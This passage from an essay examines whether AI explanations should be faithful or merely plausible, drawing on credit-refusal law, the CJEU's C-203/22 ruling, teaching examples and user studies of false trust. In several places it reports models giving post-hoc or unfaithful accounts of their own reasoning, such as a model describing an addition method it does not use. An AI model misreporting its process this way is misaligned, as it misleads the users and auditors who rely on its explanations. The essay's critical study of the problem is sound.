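If the model's predictions had been right for 90% of the hospital's patients, the doctor would have some reason to take the 80% seriously without any explanation. But that record depends on how the hospital schedules appointments, so the model might do much worse in a clinic that sees its epilepsy patients once a year. The clinic would not learn this from an explanation about blood values.

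The doctor could instead treat the explanation as an argument and ask whether these blood values are evidence of epilepsy. It wouldn't matter then what the model had relied on. But she would have to ignore the 80%, because that figure comes from the date of the last visit. If she accepted the argument and also counted the prediction as a second piece of evidence, she would be misled.

### What the law requires after a refusal

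Legislators and courts have had to decide what a company owes someone it has turned down. Their rules show which criterion they thought mattered for contesting a decision.

In the United States, lenders must tell refused applicants the specific reasons, or that they have a right to ask for them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires that these reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. It must disclose the factor even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". This is a requirement of faithfulness even at the expense of plausibility. The lender that uses loan model B would have to cite the postcode, however odd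 that seemed. (Whether it may use postcodes at all is a separate question.)

The regulation also includes sample forms that list common reasons. A lender can't tick the closest reason on the list if it wasn't a factor the lender used, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, an unofficial site that last checked the text for updates on 24 August 2026.

Lenders have to give only the principal reasons, though, and the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. They don't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

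Even with a simple scoring system, there can be more than one faithful answer. The CFPB accepts two ways of picking out the principal reasons, and any other method with substantially similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These invented scores show how the two can differ:

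| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 35 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 15 points short on debts and 20 on residence, so residence is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 30 short on debts and 25 on residence, so debts are the main reason. The lender scored both factors, and a letter that listed both would avoid the problem.

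A language model that decides on applications directly has no such table of points. A lender could ask it to write the refusal letter, and the letter might give the real reasons, but the lender couldn't tell from reading it. The lender would have to test which parts of the application caused the refusal, and those tests have the weaknesses described earlier. Complying would be easier with a system that calculates its decision from a fixed list of factors.

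In the leading European Union case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, adds that her credit score was good, which appears to conflict with the stated reason. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as EU data protection law requires. A second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do in practice.

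On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The German data protection website datenschutz notizen quotes the same phrase from paragraph 66 of the judgment. The description must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how.

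The court also ruled that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. A copy of a model's weights would fail for the same reason. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might write that it would have accepted the customer if her debts had been €2,000 lower. A statement like this is easy to understand, and an auditor can test it by rerunning the system with the lower figure.

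Faithful explanations may reveal trade secrets, a problem the CJEU also addressed. A company that claims such a secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is less explicit about actual reasons. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone. That person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank could truthfully write that a model had scored the application and that an employee had followed the score. This would explain the system's role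 but not what had determined the score, and whether it would be enough depends largely on how courts interpret "main elements". The Act's rules take effect in stages, so a bank's duties also depend on the date of the decision.

### Teaching

When a student asks for the value of 5!, a faithful explanation would describe how the model produced the number. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it may have memorized the answer, or used a method unlike any that people use. Neither would help the student learn. They recommend this explanation instead, whether or not it describes the model:

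5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120

A model's explanation of factorials helps a student if it is correct and clear as well as plausible. A student who asks about 0! might read that the answer is 0, because multiplying no numbers together leaves nothing. This would convince a beginner, but mathematicians define 0! as 1. The student can't be expected to notice the error, because someone who could reliably tell good explanations of factorials from bad ones wouldn't need the lesson. Teachers should therefore judge such explanations by whether they are correct and whether students can then work out 4! or 6! on their own.

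Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 is a good lesson for a pupil, but it would mislead a researcher studying how the model adds.

### Checking an answer

Someone who is checking an answer wants to know whether it is right, and the model's process matters only if it bears on that. Suppose a user asks for the factors of 8,051, and the model writes:

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

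The user can confirm the answer by multiplying: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051. The factors are right even if the model memorized them and added the squares afterwards, which would make the explanation a post-hoc rationalization.

This works because checking factors is much easier than finding them. Many explanations don't have that advantage. A reader can see whether the steps of an entailment tree follow, but may have no way of knowing whether its starting facts are true. If the reader can't check two of those facts, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 81%, however carefully the reader examines everything else. In such cases, links to evidence help more than further reasoning.

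Readers also have to check, but a plausible explanation can discourage them from trying. Those who lack the knowledge to check may have only the explanation to rely on.

### Studies of people's decisions

Several experiments have compared people's decisions with and without explanations. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Kim and colleagues reported a similar result for language models' explanations in 2025, but also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies.

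Palod and colleagues studied people who couldn't easily check a model's answers. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had about 25 participants and saw something different alongside the answers.

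| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

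The table doesn't support as sharp a contrast between kinds of explanation as Palod and colleagues draw. They conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But all four kinds of explanation reduced false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with no explanation. Only the one-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, by 3.8 percentage points, and they raised acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points. The summaries, like the two-sided arguments, led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

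The study is also too small to rank the explanations. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was 7.3 points lower with two-sided arguments, but even when every judgement is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points lower to 7 points higher. The result justifies testing two-sided arguments again, but it doesn't establish that they work.

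Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the chains of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, and it had no access to the process it was explaining. A feeling of understanding is therefore a poor guide for anyone who needs a faithful explanation.

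People's sense of understanding a chain of thought was also a poor guide to whether its answer was right. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. The two sets of problems may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that a sense of understanding caused the mistakes.

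In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could open and check. The verdict was right for half of the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage in place of an explanation. For each claim, participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

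| | Explanation of certainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. They reported basing 67.8% of their decisions on the evidence and 51.8% on the explanation, counting restated verdicts as explanations. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead people to rely on wrong answers when the evidence is easy to consult.

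This is consistent with the idea that people checking an answer need something they can verify. But every group had the evidence, so the study can't show how much difference the evidence made. Participants could also choose more research without penalty, which probably made them more cautious than they would be under pressure at work. They still used about a third of the wrong verdicts.

People who had an explanation were less likely to open both documents, so the explanations partly replaced the evidence. This saves time if the explanation summarizes the documents accurately, but a reader who skips them won't find out if it doesn't. Some participants did compare the explanations with the documents, and they reported that the explanations had helped them spot errors in the model's logic.

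Participants saw the evidence with the names of its sources removed, so they looked for other signs of quality. One participant was more inclined to accept a verdict if the evidence contained "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nobody could tell whether the sources were respectable. This suggests that evidence, like explanations, can be plausible without being reliable.

Both studies measured something close to what Sun calls utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals. Neither measured whether the explanations were faithful. Sun, who worked on the fact-checking study and reprints it in a doctoral thesis, treats utility as a third property besides plausibility and faithfulness.

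### Plausibility as a goal

Someone writing a speech or preparing for a debate may want only a convincing argument, which a model can supply without describing its own process. The argument's plausibility does no harm here if everyone knows the text is advocacy, although the speaker should still care whether the argument is true.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical issue when a person asks why a system made a decision and receives a text designed to convince them. Drawing on research into how people explain things to each other, they observe that people sometimes give explanations in order to persuade, but that a person who asks an AI system for one wants to understand the decision. Aiming for plausibility therefore serves a goal that the user doesn't share.

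Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness matters most when the model is wrong. If the explanation reveals how the model went wrong, the user can recognize the mistake. They compare an explanation designed to convince the user anyway to an intentional lie. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that writes a convincing explanation may not intend anything. But developers choose what to reward, and they can foresee that rewarding persuasive explanations will also make wrong decisions look better.

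Developers arguably can't make explanations understandable without considering how readers react, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't object to their doing so. They want users to understand the steps and then decide for themselves whether the steps are plausible. Experiments like the one by Palod and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish clarity from persuasiveness. A clearer explanation should help people reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones, whereas a merely persuasive one should make them accept more of both.

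### Acting on an unfaithful explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a different standard, actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. They want researchers to compare people's decisions with and without explanations, looking at accuracy, time, workload and how often people wrongly override the system. They report no such experiments.

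They don't mean actionability to replace faithfulness, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That position is hard to reconcile with their recommendation that people who make important decisions treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning. Under that recommendation, an explanation is valuable if it brings out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives, even if it doesn't reveal how the model reached its conclusion.

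A user can safely act on a model's answer without a faithful explanation if they can check the answer themselves. Suppose a model says that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, and explains that it found them by writing 8,051 as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). If the model had memorized the factors instead, this explanation is unfaithful, but the user can still confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

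The claim does hold if the user's action depends on how the model works. Suppose the user concludes from the explanation that the model can factor similar numbers and accepts its next answer without checking. The stated method would also work for 8,633, which is 93² − 4², or 89 × 97, but a model that had only memorized the factors of 8,051 could get it wrong. An unfaithful explanation is just as unsafe for a developer repairing a model or an applicant deciding whether to pay off her debts.

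Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend some uses of this second kind. They suggest that developers, regulators and affected people could use a model's explanations to audit and contest automated decisions, which requires faithfulness. They also want language models to translate the results of technical explanation methods into ordinary words for non-experts. The translation has to be faithful to those results. They warn that a model may leave out or invent causes, so they recommend checking the text before anyone relies on it.

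In their medical proposal, a model would list the evidence for and against several possible diagnoses, and the doctor would decide. She could check each item against the patient's record, but that wouldn't settle the diagnosis the way one multiplication confirms a factorization. Every item could be true and the list could still omit a test result that pointed to another disease. Faithfulness wouldn't protect her from this, because a faithful account of the model's reasoning would also omit any result the model had ignored. She would have to look for contrary evidence herself, or ask someone else to.
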